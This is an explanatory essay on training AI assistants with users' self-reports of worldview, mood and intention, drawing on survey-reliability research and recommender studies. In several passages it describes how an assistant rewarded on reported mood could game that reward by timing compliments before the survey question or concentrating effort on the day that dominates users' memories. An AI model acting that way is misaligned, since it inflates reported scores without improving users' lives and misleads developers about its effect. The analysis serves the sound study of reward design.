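# Training AI on what people report about themselves: reliability and reward gaming

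## How a self-report becomes a training signal

A self-report is a statement people make about themselves, such as what they believe, how they feel or what they intend to do. Pollsters, psychologists and doctors depend on self-reports because no instrument measures beliefs or moods directly. AI developers have begun to depend on them too, or on something close to them. A large language model (a program that learns to write replies from a large amount of text) usually goes through a second stage of training, in which people judge its answers and the developer adjusts the model towards the answers they liked. This works tolerably for summaries or code. It is harder for advice about a marriage, because the reply a user likes at the time may not be the one that does them good. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) make this case in *Position* and suggest asking users again days or weeks later.

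A *self-report signal* is a person's statement about their own worldview, mood or intention, which a developer uses to decide how to update a model. Imagine an assistant that puts three questions to each of its users every week:

- How far do you agree that "most people can be trusted"? (0–100)
- How is your mood now? (0–100)
- Do you intend to act on the advice you received? (yes or no)

The developer combines the answers into a score. In the simplest version, a higher number or a yes counts as a better week. This seems harmless for mood but is odd for trust, because a user who has just lost money to a fraudster may have good reason to lower their trust rating, and the assistant loses points when they do.

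### Ratings, clicks and self-reports

A thumbs-up rates a reply, as does the heart that users of Meta's assistant can attach to a message, so neither is a self-report signal. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a model that Meta trained to predict the heart reaction. A user can give a reply a heart and report a mood of 30 a minute later without contradicting herself, because only the mood score describes how she feels.

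A click is even further from a self-report, because the user states nothing. Platforms record clicks, viewing time and return visits, and infer from them what people want, but the inference is imprecise. In *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction*, Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues (2025) examined more than two million interactions on a commercial recommendation platform for which users had also answered a satisfaction survey. People who gave higher ratings had typically finished more of the item, but reported satisfaction varied widely among interactions with the same degree of completion. *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (2026), a study of AI-written search summaries, collected both explicit scores and behaviour logs for the same task.

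Behaviour is not necessarily a worse measure than self-report. *Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm* (2025) describes a health-app trial whose team considered using short questionnaires during the day as the reward for its algorithm. The team rejected them because they would burden participants, many answers would probably be missing, and reported behaviour might not match real behaviour. It rewarded interaction with the app instead, but recognised that this measure was also flawed, because a participant whose habits have improved may stop opening the app.

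Ratings and self-reports sometimes overlap. "Are you satisfied with this video?" is worded as a question about the user, but the answer serves as a rating of the video. Satisfaction surveys like this therefore provide much evidence about how training on answers works, but less about reports of belief or mood.

### From the person to the model and back

Follow one user of the weekly assistant through a full turn of the loop.

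1. She is in some *state*, meaning what is true of her whatever she reports. She is wary of strangers, fairly cheerful, and half decided to write to her landlord as the assistant advised.
2. The assistant puts its question. The wording, the scale and the hour all affect which part of her state comes to mind.
3. She answers: 45, 70, yes. Or she closes the window, and the developer learns nothing about her week.
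4. The developer uses her answers, with those of many other users, to train a *reward model*: a second model that reads a conversation and predicts a score for it.
5. Training then adjusts the *policy*, which is the assistant itself, seen as a rule that turns a conversation into a reply. Replies with high predicted scores become more probable.
6. The adjusted assistant talks to her the following week.
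7. That conversation changes her a little. It may cheer her up, shift her opinion of strangers or firm up a plan, and she brings the altered state to the next round of questions.

People's self-reports train the system, and the system in turn affects what those people are reporting on, so a rise in next month's scores has more than one possible cause.

Step 4 needs a reward model because most users don't answer surveys. On the platform that Christakopoulou and colleagues studied, about 2% of surveys got a response. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) reports a click-through rate below 2% for a one-question form under a video. Training needs a score for every conversation, so the reward model has to predict the missing answers.

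For language models the usual way to build one starts from comparisons. A person reads replies A and B and picks the better. The Bradley-Terry model supposes that each reply has a hidden score R and that the choice depends on the gap between the scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(R(A) − R(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. When two replies have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50% chance of winning. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring reply a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Training searches for scores that make people's recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising −log σ(R(chosen) − R(rejected)) over all the pairs. Because the formula uses only the gap between scores, adding 10 to every score changes no prediction, so a score of 4 does not by itself mean that anybody is well off.

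Self-reports fit this scheme awkwardly because a person can compare two replies side by side but lives through only one version of her week. The developer can train the reward model to predict the number she reports, or divide the scale into high and low answers and predict the probability of a high one. The developer can also pair weeks and label the one with the higher report as preferred. However, comparing two people's weeks mixes differences in how they feel with differences in how they use the scale, while comparing two weeks of one person's life attributes to the assistant the effects of everything else that happened in between.

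In *reinforcement learning* (step 5), the policy writes a reply, the reward model scores it, and an update shifts the policy's parameters in the direction that would make that reply more probable, in proportion to the score. Over many thousands of replies, high-scoring replies become more common and low-scoring ones become rarer. Developers commonly add a penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point. The procedure uses R throughout in place of the person's actual state.

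### What a report is made of

A simple equation helps to sort out what can go wrong between the state and the answer:

report = state + systematic bias + random error

Suppose the user's true mood is 50. She dislikes sounding gloomy, which adds about 12 points to every answer, and her finger lands a few points to either side of where she aims. If the assistant could ask her four times while her mood stayed the same, she might answer 58, 66, 61 and 63, which average 62. Four hundred more answers would make the estimate of 62 more precise but no closer to 50, because averaging reduces random error but not systematic bias.

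*Reliability* is how consistently a person gives the same answer when nothing about them has changed. *Validity* is how well an answer measures what the developer thinks it measures. Her answers are fairly reliable, but they misstate her mood by 12 points. For a group, statisticians express reliability as the share of the variance in the reports that is not due to random error. If the reports have a variance of 400 and random error accounts for 100 of it, reliability is 0.75. Stable differences in bias between people count towards that 0.75, as do real differences in mood, so reports can have high reliability and still contain a good deal of error.

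Whether a stable bias in someone's self-reports harms the training depends on how the developer computes the reward. If the reward is the change in a person's rating since last week, the bias cancels out, although the change includes random error from two ratings instead of one. If the reward depends on how the person's rating compares with other people's, the bias remains. *Offline Contextual Multi-armed Bandits for Mobile Health Interventions* (2020) describes an example of the second case, an algorithm for recommending ways to manage emotions whose reward came from participants' own 0–10 ratings of how well an attempt had worked. The researchers converted each rating to a yes or no, using the average over all users as the threshold. Someone who never gives more than a 4 could then fall below the threshold with every strategy, including the ones that helped.

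A bias that varies with the assistant's reply is worse than one that stays constant. If the assistant ends the week with a compliment just before the mood question appears, the bias may raise the reported mood while the actual mood stays at 50. The assistant then receives the same reward as if the person's mood had improved by that amount.

### How close existing systems come

The closest equivalent among chat models is training on what users write back. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to classify users' messages in WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. About 26.5% were renewed attempts that contained feedback, such as a request for more detail, and 1.25% were outright praise. In their first method, user-guided rewrites, a model revises a reply in response to the user's complaint, and training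 favours the revision over the original. Their second method covers requests that drew no complaint. The model writes 64 candidate replies, and a reward model picks the best and worst for that user, based on a "persona" that a language model has derived from the user's earlier conversations.

Both methods then use a rule with the Bradley-Terry form, which applies the logistic function σ to a difference. The rule scores a reply by how much more probable it is under the model in training than under a frozen reference copy. In a small study with ten human judges, the two trained versions beat the model they started from in 72.6% and 74.0% of comparisons. The raw messages were poor material, though. On a test that another language model graded, user-guided rewrites gained 2.5 points without quality filtering and 23.4 points with it.

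This is indirect evidence about self-reports. The users were complaining about answers, and the persona is a model's guess about a person who never saw or confirmed it. The training data also stayed fixed, so users' responses to the trained model never became new training data.

Recommender systems, the programs that choose which video or post a person sees next, have been trained on self-reports. Christakopoulou and colleagues added a second output to their recommender that estimates the chance that a user would have rated each item they consumed 4 or 5 out of 5. The reward was engagement multiplied by that chance, or zero if the chance was below 0.75. For over a month, they compared this version on live traffic with one trained on engagement alone, adding new interactions to the training data within a day. The new version received 0.48% more five-star answers and 1.89% fewer one- and two-star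 answers.

The team had too few real survey answers to measure the main result, so it used another model's predictions of those answers. By this measure, satisfied engagement rose by 0.23% and unsatisfied engagement fell by 0.93%. The result therefore depends on using one model to evaluate another, although the two had different designs. Dislikes, which the satisfaction predictor had never used, also fell by 1.11%. Similarly, YouTube says it counts viewing as "valued watchtime" only if people rate it four or five stars, and it uses a model to predict the ratings of viewers who skip the survey. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports a small survey-trained layer for Facebook's short videos.

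In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) simulated a feed that followed people's stated wishes. In February 2023, for each of 806 Twitter users, they collected the first ten tweets that the platform's engagement-driven algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They asked each user about every tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it. Users valued the algorithm's political tweets less than the recent ones, by 0.18 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely answers spread).

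Users answered yes, indifferent or no to whether they wanted to see each of about twenty tweets. Re-ranking the tweets by these answers produced a feed with less anger and partisanship than the algorithm's. However, nearly all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the user's political opponents, and the amount of hostility towards those opponents stayed about the same. The pool of tweets was small, half of it had been chosen for engagement, and nobody trained a model on the answers. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that stated preferences are free of the bias people find in algorithms.

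All of these answers grade a reply, a video or a tweet, but people's reports about themselves have also served as rewards in smaller or narrower systems. One example is a ranking model at Meta that uses reports of intention. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey that asked users straight after a video how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like it. The survey gathered 63,708 answers in 18 countries. Adding these answers to a forecast of who would come back the next day raised its accuracy from 78% to 83%, while adding answers about whether the video had been worth the user's time made no detectable difference. The team then trained a simple model to predict the answers about returning and used its predictions to move videos up or down the ranking. In a 14-day live test, sessions per user rose by 0.030 percentage points, with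 a margin of error of 0.026, and the prevalence of content that users reported fell by 1.36 points.

Their checks test validity for only one purpose, forecasting return visits. None of them involves asking the same person the same question twice, so the reliability of the answer remains unknown. A forecast of return visits also doesn't show that returning was good for anyone.

For mood, the clearest case is StayWell, a programme of supportive text messages during the COVID-19 pandemic. Its protocol, *A Text Messaging Intervention for Coping With Social Distancing During COVID-19*, describes a policy that chose the type and time of each message to maximise the rise in participants' reported mood. It used two linear regression models, refitted every morning. The trial judged the policy by standard questionnaires on depression and anxiety, rather than by the reported mood it was trained to improve.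 *Personalizing a mental health texting intervention using reinforcement learning* reports that symptoms fell by about a quarter in every group, including the people who received messages at random and those who received only mood prompts. The learned policy had no overall advantage. A post hoc analysis found a benefit for participants with mild depression scores, but this result is tentative and needs further study.

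None of these systems was trained on reported worldview, though others may have been. Research on political persuasion is a likely place to look, since experimenters there often ask people how much they agree with a statement before and after a conversation with a model, and those ratings are already in a form that could serve as a reward. There seems to be no published work on a large language model trained on worldview, mood and intention together, so most predictions about the weekly assistant have to be based on survey research, ratings of AI answers and feedback buttons.

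## Reports of worldview: how stable and how accurate

Suppose a user of the weekly assistant rates her agreement that "most people can be trusted" at 45 one week and 70 the next. She may have changed her mind, she may have had no view either time, or the question may be too vague to measure her view precisely. Political scientists found the same pattern when they asked the same voters the same questions twice, and they have argued over these explanations for sixty years.

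### Voters who changed sides

Converse (1964), in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, used a panel study that interviewed the same American voters three times over four years about policies such as school desegregation, foreign aid and the government's role in housing. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in successive interviews, when 10 in 20 would have done so by chance. For a question that divides the public evenly, that is a correlation of about 0.3, where 1 would mean that everybody kept to their side and 0 that the first answer did not help predict the second. Using roll-call votes, Converse estimated that 18 in 20 members of Congress would keep to their side, a correlation of about 0.8. Voters' party loyalty was also far steadier than their opinion on any of the policies.

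People do change their minds over two years. The odd thing was that they seemed to change them no further over four. The first interview predicted the third as well as the second interview did, whereas opinions that drift ought to drift further in twice the time. Converse proposed a "black and white" model in which some people hold a fixed opinion and everyone else answers at random. An answer from someone who holds no opinion is a *non-attitude*. If a share s of the public has fixed opinions and the rest toss coins, then

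share on the same side twice = s + (1 − s)/2

and 13 in 20 implies that s is 0.3. The model fitted one question almost perfectly, on whether government or private business should provide things like housing and electric power. Converse reckoned that less than 20% of the electorate had a real opinion about it. Other questions fitted less well, which he put down to a small group of people who had genuinely changed their minds.

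Consistent answers don't identify the people with opinions, either. Someone who answers a two-option question at random has a one in four chance of giving the same answer three times in a row. If 20 people in 100 have fixed opinions and the other 80 guess, about 40 will give the same answer in all three interviews, and about half of those will have guessed.

### Blaming the questions

Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, estimated how much error comes from vague questions and answer options. He applied the estimates to Converse's study and concluded that vagueness explained nearly all of the inconsistency. On this account, voters have steady opinions that the questions measure only roughly. This explains the lack of drift equally well, because a fixed opinion with new error at each interview gives the same correlation after two years as after four.

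With only two interviews the accounts are hard to tell apart. Smith and Stephenson, writing for the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, point out that a retest picks up measurement error and true change together. A third interview helps. Suppose that the question is equally reliable each time and that what happens to opinions in the second interval doesn't depend on what happened in the first. Then each correlation is the reliability of the question, ρ, multiplied by the stability of the underlying opinion, s:

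r₁₂ = ρ·s₁₂  r₂₃ = ρ·s₂₃  r₁₃ = ρ·s₁₂·s₂₃

which gives ρ = r₁₂·r₂₃ / r₁₃. If all three correlations are 0.3, reliability is 0.3 and stability is 1: opinions have stayed exactly where they were, and the question is a very poor instrument. However, a public in which 30% have fixed opinions and 70% toss coins produces the same three correlations. The third interview can rule out drift, but it cannot tell a bad question from an absent opinion.

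Each side therefore needed other evidence. Converse picked out people who had raised an issue themselves elsewhere in the interview, and found that their answers on it were much steadier, approaching the stability of party loyalty. That is hard to explain if the questions were too vague for everybody. Achen, however, estimated how erratic each respondent was and found only slight differences across the population, which is evidence against a theory that divides the public into people with real opinions and people who guess. He also noted that the researchers had reworded the questions for members of Congress because the original wording was too simplistic to answer easily. This weakens Converse's claim that politicians' opinions are more consistent with one another than voters' are.

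### Asking more than once

If single questions are noisy, a researcher can ask several and average the answers. *The Strength of Issues* (Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder, 2008) does this for groups of questions on the same broad policy area, and argues that people's opinions on each area are much more stable than their answers to any one question suggest.

The Spearman-Brown formula gives the gain to expect. Take k questions that measure the same thing equally well. Adding up the answers multiplies the variance due to real differences between people by k², because those differences point the same way every time. It multiplies the variance due to random error by only k, because independent errors partly cancel. If ρ is the reliability of one question, the reliability of the average is therefore

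k²ρ / (k²ρ + k(1 − ρ)) = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

If one question has a reliability of 0.6, the average of three such questions has a reliability of about 0.82. If each question has a reliability of 0.3, averaging three gives only 0.56, and it takes ten to pass 0.8.

Modern questions may do better than 0.3. *Measurement error when surveying issue positions* separates the variation in answers to policy questions into the opinion itself, a tendency to agree, the effect of the question format and random error. On average, 76% of the variation was valid and 23% was random error. Five-point scales generally did better than eleven-point ones, so the assistant's 0–100 scale may offer users finer distinctions than they can reliably make.

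Averaging does not settle the argument about non-attitudes. Suppose the same 30% of people hold firm and consistent views on all ten questions in a set, while the other 70% answer at random. The formula still gives a reliability of 0.81, because the firm 30% score at the two ends of the scale in every interview and the guessers score near the middle. The scale would be reliable for the population but nearly useless for most of the people in it. This is an extreme case, since Converse himself found that different issues engage different people, with only modest overlap, and Achen's evidence that people differ little in how erratic they are also counts against it. But a developer who wants to reward an assistant for changes in individual users needs to know how reliable the least interested users' answers are, and a single figure for everybody can hide that.

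### Opinions made while answering

Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, reject the assumption that a person has either one opinion on an issue or none. They start with data from Americans interviewed in January and again in June 1980. Between 45% and 55% gave the same answer both times, compared with about 30% expected by chance. Much of the change was into or out of the middle and "unsure" categories. Among people who took a side both times, 76% took the same side on relations with Russia and 80% did so on government services.

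They propose that most people have reasons for both sides of most issues, which they call considerations. People answer by averaging the considerations in their mind at that moment, which are more likely to be ones they have thought about recently. The result is a *constructed preference*, an opinion formed while answering. One teacher in their study emphatically favoured more government spending in May, because schools were in crisis. In June the same teacher wanted spending cut because government was too big, and didn't mention schools. The teacher may have held both thoughts all along.

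A person whose views are settled can still give unstable answers. Suppose our user has ten considerations about trusting people, six in favour and four against, and only one comes to mind each time she answers. She has a 60% chance of agreeing that people can be trusted, and a 52% chance of giving the same answer in two interviews (0.6² + 0.4²), although nothing about her has changed. If the assistant has just helped her report a scam, each of her four doubts might be twice as likely to come to mind as each reason for trust. Her chance of agreeing would then drop to 6 in 14, or 43%. In the terms of the earlier equation, the conversation would have turned random error into systematic bias.

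If the account is right, the order of questions should affect people's answers, and it does. In a Cold War experiment that Zaller and Feldman describe, 37% of Americans were willing to let communist reporters into the United States, compared with 73% of those who had first answered a question about letting American reporters into Russia. Answers about abortion likewise depend on whether the preceding questions concern religion or women's rights. These effects occur among well-informed people as well as the uninformed, so non-attitudes are unlikely to explain them. Lauderdale, Hanretty and Vivyan mention in *Decomposing Public Opinion* that many of these effects may instead come from new information. Somebody who has never considered that the Russians could retaliate learns of that possibility from the question about American reporters, and may keep the new opinion.

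To study these considerations more directly, Zaller and Feldman used a 1987 survey that interviewed 457 people in May and 360 of them again in June. Interviewers asked some people what had gone through their minds just after they answered a question, and asked others to stop and think about each side of the question before answering. Between 36% and 48% of the first group showed some ambivalence, depending on the issue, compared with about 75% of the second. Remarks made after answering correlated with the answers at about 0.7, while remarks made beforehand correlated at only about 0.4. The researchers attribute much of this gap to errors in recording the answers, and they accept that such correlations cannot prove that the thoughts caused the answers. The remarks made beforehand are the fairer test, because people who have just given an answer may come up with reasons to suit it.

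According to the theory, a user's answers to three questions in one sitting draw on the same day's thoughts, so their errors are not independent and averaging them raises reliability less than the Spearman-Brown formula predicts. Asking one question on each of three days would sample more of what the user thinks, provided that the assistant hasn't steered the user towards the same thoughts every time.

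### Defending an answer nobody gave

*Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) reports an experiment on how readily people find reasons to suit an answer. The researchers stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate twelve moral statements on paper, from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half rated statements about general principles, such as whether a society should put its citizens' welfare above their personal integrity. The rest rated statements about issues then in the Swedish news, such as government surveillance of e-mail.

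The clipboard was rigged to reverse some of the statements. When participants turned over the first page, a slip of paper carrying those statements stuck to the back of the board and exposed versions with the opposite meaning. For example, "ought to be forbidden" became "ought to be permitted", while the participant's rating stayed the same. The experimenter then asked participants to read out and explain three of their answers, two of which now meant the reverse of what they had marked. To avoid misunderstanding, the experimenter also put the reversed position to them as a question, such as "So you do agree that surveillance should be permitted?"

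Participants either corrected the reversal or said afterwards that something had felt wrong in just under half of cases, and 69% of them missed at least one. Three raters, who did not know the original answers, read transcripts of the explanations, and 53% of participants made at least one argument that all three judged to support the opposite of what they had marked. The undetected reversals moved answers by an average of 4.4 points on the 1-to-9 scale, so the original answers were, on average, well away from the midpoint. People with extreme ratings noticed more often, but they still missed 31.4% of reversals of answers at 1 or 9. Participants who said they held strong moral opinions were no more likely to notice than the rest.

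The study shows that a fluent defence of an answer is poor evidence that the answer was the person's own. An assistant that asks "You said 70 last week; is that still right?" may get agreement and a plausible reason even if the person entered 70 by mistake. Hall and colleagues argue against concluding that the participants had no moral views, since that would mean half the Swedish population has no view on the most prominent moral questions of the day. Participants had good reason to trust a page they had filled in themselves, and an experimenter was telling them what it meant. The experiment also doesn't measure reliability, because nobody rated the original statements a second time without interference.

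It is less clear whether the new position lasts. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) note that people in such experiments have gone on to prefer the swapped option, but that this shift was seen within seconds of the choice. Psychologists call the failure to notice the swap choice blindness, and they have found it in several other domains, including choices of jam and tea.

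### Errors that averaging leaves in place

Some people tend to agree with any statement they are shown, which survey researchers call acquiescence or agreement bias. Averaging several statements worded in the same direction does not remove this bias, but reversing the wording of one of them helps. If agreement bias adds 8 points to every rating, a user whose true position is 50 gives 58 to "most people can be trusted" and 58 to "most people would cheat you if they could". The developer flips the second rating to 42 (100 − 58), and the two average 50.

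Another remedy is to stop asking for agreement. *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Construct-Specific Response Options* (2005) contrasts the agree/disagree format, which survey designers have used heavily since the 1930s, with questions whose answers name amounts of what is being measured. For trust, the options might run from "almost nobody can be trusted" to "almost everybody can". A user then has no statement to agree with, although she may still favour one end of the list.

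Agreement bias seems fairly small in questions about policy. *Measurement error when surveying issue positions* found little of it. Achen doubted that it explained the stability in his results, because giving liberal answers to both civil-rights questions meant agreeing with one and disagreeing with the other, and the two sets of answers were still closely correlated. Courtesy could matter more with an assistant that has been friendly to the respondent all week, which neither study tested.

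Social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make one look good, is harder to remove. On questions about trust, the flattering answer is probably the generous one. Reversing the statement doesn't cancel the bias, because a person who wants to seem generous will agree with a trusting statement and disagree with a cynical one. Survey researchers have traced some of the error they once blamed on social desirability to other causes, but a retest will not expose the bias where it operates consistently.

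Groups can also read an item differently. If one user takes "most people" to mean her neighbours and another takes it to mean strangers in a city, they could be equally trusting but report 75 and 45. Zaller and Feldman remark that researchers have long known that people answer identical questions as if they were about different topics. In their own data, Black respondents raised more considerations than white respondents about government aid to minorities. This suggests that the same wording brings different material to mind in different people, but not that the groups understood the words differently. Reliability could be high in both groups despite the problem, because each group could consistently answer its own version of the question. Scoring only the change in a user's answers avoids this problem, as it does other stable biases, provided her reading stays the same. But an assistant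 that spends a month discussing online fraud with her may change whom she has in mind when she reads "most people".

### Broad outlooks

Most of this research concerns opinions on policies such as foreign aid, but a worldview is broader than that. Psychologists led by Jeremy Clifton have tried to measure worldviews through *primal world beliefs*, or primals, which are beliefs about the general character of the world. They searched hundreds of historical texts and more than 80,000 tweets for statements about the world as a whole, and identified 26 primals. The overarching one is that the world is good. Beneath it are the beliefs that the world is safe, enticing (interesting and beautiful) and alive (interacting with people purposefully). Their questionnaire has a short version with 18 items.

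*PrimeX* (Koncel-Kedziorski, Joshi and Paek, 2025) describes primals as stable over time, based on earlier psychological research. This is plausible, but comparing primal scores with the answers of Converse's voters could mislead. A primal score combines several answers, so by the Spearman-Brown formula it should be more stable than the answer to a single policy question, even if the underlying belief is no firmer. A fair comparison would average the answers to equally many policy questions, and Ansolabehere and colleagues found that averages of this kind are stable too.

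If a stated worldview means something, it should help to predict what else the same person thinks. *PrimeX*, a dataset for testing this, contains answers from 858 US residents to the 18 items and to 30 opinion questions on biomedical and food issues, economic inequality and the state of America in 2050, along with written explanations of nine of the opinions. The strongest correlation was 0.34, between believing that the world is good and expecting children to have a better standard of living in future. This is fairly large for personality research, where 0.19 is typical, but it leaves almost nine-tenths of the variation in that opinion unexplained.

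Primals correlated most strongly with the questions about 2050, and Koncel-Kedziorski and colleagues suggest that primals may capture how people see the future better than how they see the present. Some of the correlation may instead come from question order, if answers depend on what people have just been thinking about. Everyone answered the questions in the same order, with the set on 2050 immediately before the worldview items.

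The team also asked two language models to predict people's opinions. Given a person's demographic details and nine of their opinions, OpenAI's GPT-4o predicted their other answers correctly 45.2% of the time. Adding the person's primals raised this to 46.2%, and adding their explanations instead raised it to 48.1%. A smaller model, Mistral 7B, got worse with the primals, falling from 44.4% to 41.9%. When the models predicted opinions on topics they had seen nothing about, the primals improved both models' accuracy by less than one percentage point. The highest achievable score may be well below 100%, since Zaller and Feldman's respondents matched their own earlier answers only about half the time. *PrimeX* questioned each person in a single session, so it cannot show how often its participants would have repeated their own answers.

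Since most users skip surveys, the weekly assistant would need to predict their worldview from what they say about other things. Koncel-Kedziorski and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o to do this on 430 participants and tested it on the other 428, measuring the average squared error on a scale from 0 to 5. Training reduced the error for "the world is good" from 0.56 to 0.46, a statistically significant improvement. But scores on that belief had a standard deviation of 0.68 across the whole sample, so predicting the average score for everyone would also have given an error of about 0.46. For "the world is safe", the trained model's error was 0.69, somewhat better than the error of about 0.81 from predicting the average. A reward model that relied on predictions this weak would mostly be assigning its users the worldview of the average participant.

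## Reports of mood: momentary feeling, memory and well-being

A trust rating that jumps 25 points in a week looks suspicious because people expect a worldview to last. Moods change, so answers to the assistant's question "How is your mood now?" should vary over time, which makes it harder to tell a good measure from a bad one.

The wording matters too, because a question about mood can tap any of three quantities:

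- *Momentary feeling* is how the user feels as she answers.
- *Remembered feeling* is what she reports when the question is "How has your mood been this week?"
- *Life satisfaction* is her judgement of her life as a whole, which need not involve much feeling at all.

A user with toothache might rate her current mood at 30, her week at 60 and her life at 80, and be right each time. Standard questionnaires often ask about a recent period, as the weekly rating does. The PHQ-2, a two-question screen for depression, normally asks how often symptoms have bothered a person over the past two weeks.

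### Telling a change of mood from an error

In the last section, low agreement between two interviews suggested a poor question or a missing opinion. Low agreement between two mood ratings may instead reflect a real change in mood. Suppose that mood ratings from many users have a variance of 390 (these numbers are invented), with 150 from lasting differences between people, 175 from real ups and downs within each person, and 65 from random error. Two ratings from the same person a month apart share only the lasting differences, so they correlate at 150/390, or 0.38, which is not much better than the 0.3 that Converse found for a typical policy question. Yet only a sixth of the variance is error, so the reliability of the ratings is 325/390, or 0.83. The correlation is lower than the reliability because people's moods change over the month.

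Psychologists avoid this with *experience sampling*, asking people short questions several times a day as they go about their lives. *Moment-to-Moment Transfer of Positive Emotions in Daily Life* describes a typical set-up. Participants wore a wristwatch that beeped at an unpredictable moment in each of ten 90-minute blocks between 7.30 am and 10.30 pm, for five or six days. They rated their mood at once, so they had little to remember, and the researchers discarded any form completed more than 15 minutes after the beep.

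Asking people often how they feel shows how much their ratings change, but not how much of that change is real. To find out, researchers can ask the same question twice within seconds, before the feeling has had time to change. Egon Dejonckheere, a psychologist at Tilburg University, describes such a test in m-Path's *How do you assess the reliability of single-item ratings in ESM*, an article for people who use the platform to run these studies. For a week, 91 people received ten prompts a day and rated twelve emotions on 0–100 sliders. Each prompt repeated one randomly chosen emotion.

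If the feeling is the same both times, it drops out when the researcher subtracts one rating from the other:

difference = (feeling + error₁) − (feeling + error₂) = error₁ − error₂

The variance of this difference is twice the variance of a single error, so the typical error is the square root of half the average squared difference. The team estimated it at about 8 points out of 100. Error made up about 27% of the variation within a person, so by this test a single slider has a within-person reliability of about 0.73. Ratings near either end of the scale were less noisy because they had less room to vary.

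The method may slightly overestimate the slider's reliability, because someone who remembers where she put it ten seconds ago may put it back in the same place. To deal with such problems, the researchers also tried repeating the question after a short delay and extrapolating back to a delay of zero.

An error of 8 points makes it hard for the weekly assistant to detect changes in a user's mood. If that is the standard deviation of the error in one rating, the difference between two ratings has a standard deviation of 8 × √2, or about 11. A user whose mood has not changed since last week will often appear to have gained or lost 10 points.

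Asking about several emotions might help. *Social Mismatch and Affective Wellbeing* used four positive and four negative emotions. The reliability for telling people apart was 0.83 for the positive score and 0.80 for the negative, and the reliability for detecting changes within one person was 0.74 and 0.68. A developer who rewards changes in individual users needs the lower, within-person figures.

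Four questions seem no more reliable here than one slider, but the two methods count different things as error. The reliability of the four-question score depends on how closely the emotions rise and fall together, so a user who is relaxed but tired lowers it even if both her answers are accurate. The repeated slider counts no error when a user gives the same answer each time.

### Remembering how it felt

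Asking about the whole week would interrupt the user much less often, but people do not seem to average their feelings when they look back.

In the best-known demonstration, *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993), Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues had 32 students hold one hand in 14°C water for a minute. In another trial, the students did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which was still unpleasant. Asked which trial they would rather repeat, 69% chose the longer one, although it included all the discomfort of the shorter one and added more. According to the *peak-end* account, people judge a past experience mostly by its most intense and final moments, and give little weight to how long it lasted.

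Under the rule, a user can remember a week with a lower average mood as the better one. If her mood is 60 every day of one week, her average is 60. If in another week it is 50 for six days and then 80 on a Sunday that the assistant makes delightful, her average is about 54. But if she remembers each week as the midpoint of its peak and its end, she reports 60 for the first week and 80 for the second. Rewarding the assistant for remembered mood would therefore train it to concentrate its efforts on Sunday.

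The cold-water trials lasted at most 90 seconds. The rule may fit a week much less well, because a week contains many events that a person may remember for other reasons. Daily ratings would avoid this problem, but users who ignore a weekly survey are unlikely to answer a daily one.

### The first answer is different

People who answer the same questionnaire repeatedly often report less distress over time, without any obvious reason to feel better. Researchers used to suspect the later answers, because they assumed people under-report once they are used to the questions. Shrout, Stadler and colleagues (2017), in *Initial elevation bias in subjective reports*, tested whether the first answers might instead be too high. In four field studies, two with 870 people and the others with 246 and 141, they randomly assigned people to start at different times, so that on a given date they could compare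 people answering for the first time with similar people who had answered before.

The results suggested that the first answer was too high. The bias was larger for feelings than for behaviour, and larger for negative feelings and physical symptoms than for positive feelings. *Bias in Self Reports* (2022) again found this elevation for negative experiences in online samples.

Other studies have found little initial elevation. *Little Evidence for Consistent Initial Elevation Bias in Self-Reported Momentary Affect* re-examined seven experience-sampling studies to see whether the pattern, reported mainly among students, held more widely. It found little consistent evidence that it did, which conflicts with the original studies. *No initial elevation on personality self reports* tested 3,329 people online and found that ratings of personality and life satisfaction were not strongly affected.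 This fits the original studies fairly well, since neither personality nor life satisfaction is a passing negative feeling. *Intensive, Repeated Self-Report Measures*, an overview of problems with these measures, treats elevation as a small to medium effect with some evidence against it, and adds that people may come to read a question differently after answering it many times.

Where the bias does occur, scoring the change in a user's ratings does not cancel it, because the error shrinks after the first week. If an assistant asks new users how stressed they are, they will seem to calm down in the second week whatever the assistant does.

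In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), participants felt less lonely after each daily session with a chatbot than before it. But loneliness also fell over the week in the control group, which the researchers attribute to the repeated measurement. Some of the improvement in every group of the StayWell trial may also have come from the elevation in first answers wearing off, though the pandemic was changing at the same time. The simplest precaution is to discard each user's first answer, or at least never base a reward on it.

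### Does a good mood improve a whole life?

Reports of life satisfaction would be a poor training signal if people judged their lives by their mood at the time. Schwarz and Clore argued in 1983 that people do this. In their telephone interviews, people reported more satisfaction with their lives on sunny days than on rainy ones. The difference disappeared when the interviewer mentioned the weather first. Schwarz and Clore concluded that people treat their current mood as evidence about their lives unless they have a reason to discount it.

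The effect of current mood on reported life satisfaction became one of the most cited findings about well-being surveys, but it has not held up well. In 2017, Yap and colleagues published nine close and looser replications, each with 118 to 401 people. Most found no significant effect, and the effects that did appear were much smaller than the early ones. The early studies used small samples, which tend to produce a significant result only when they overestimate the effect.

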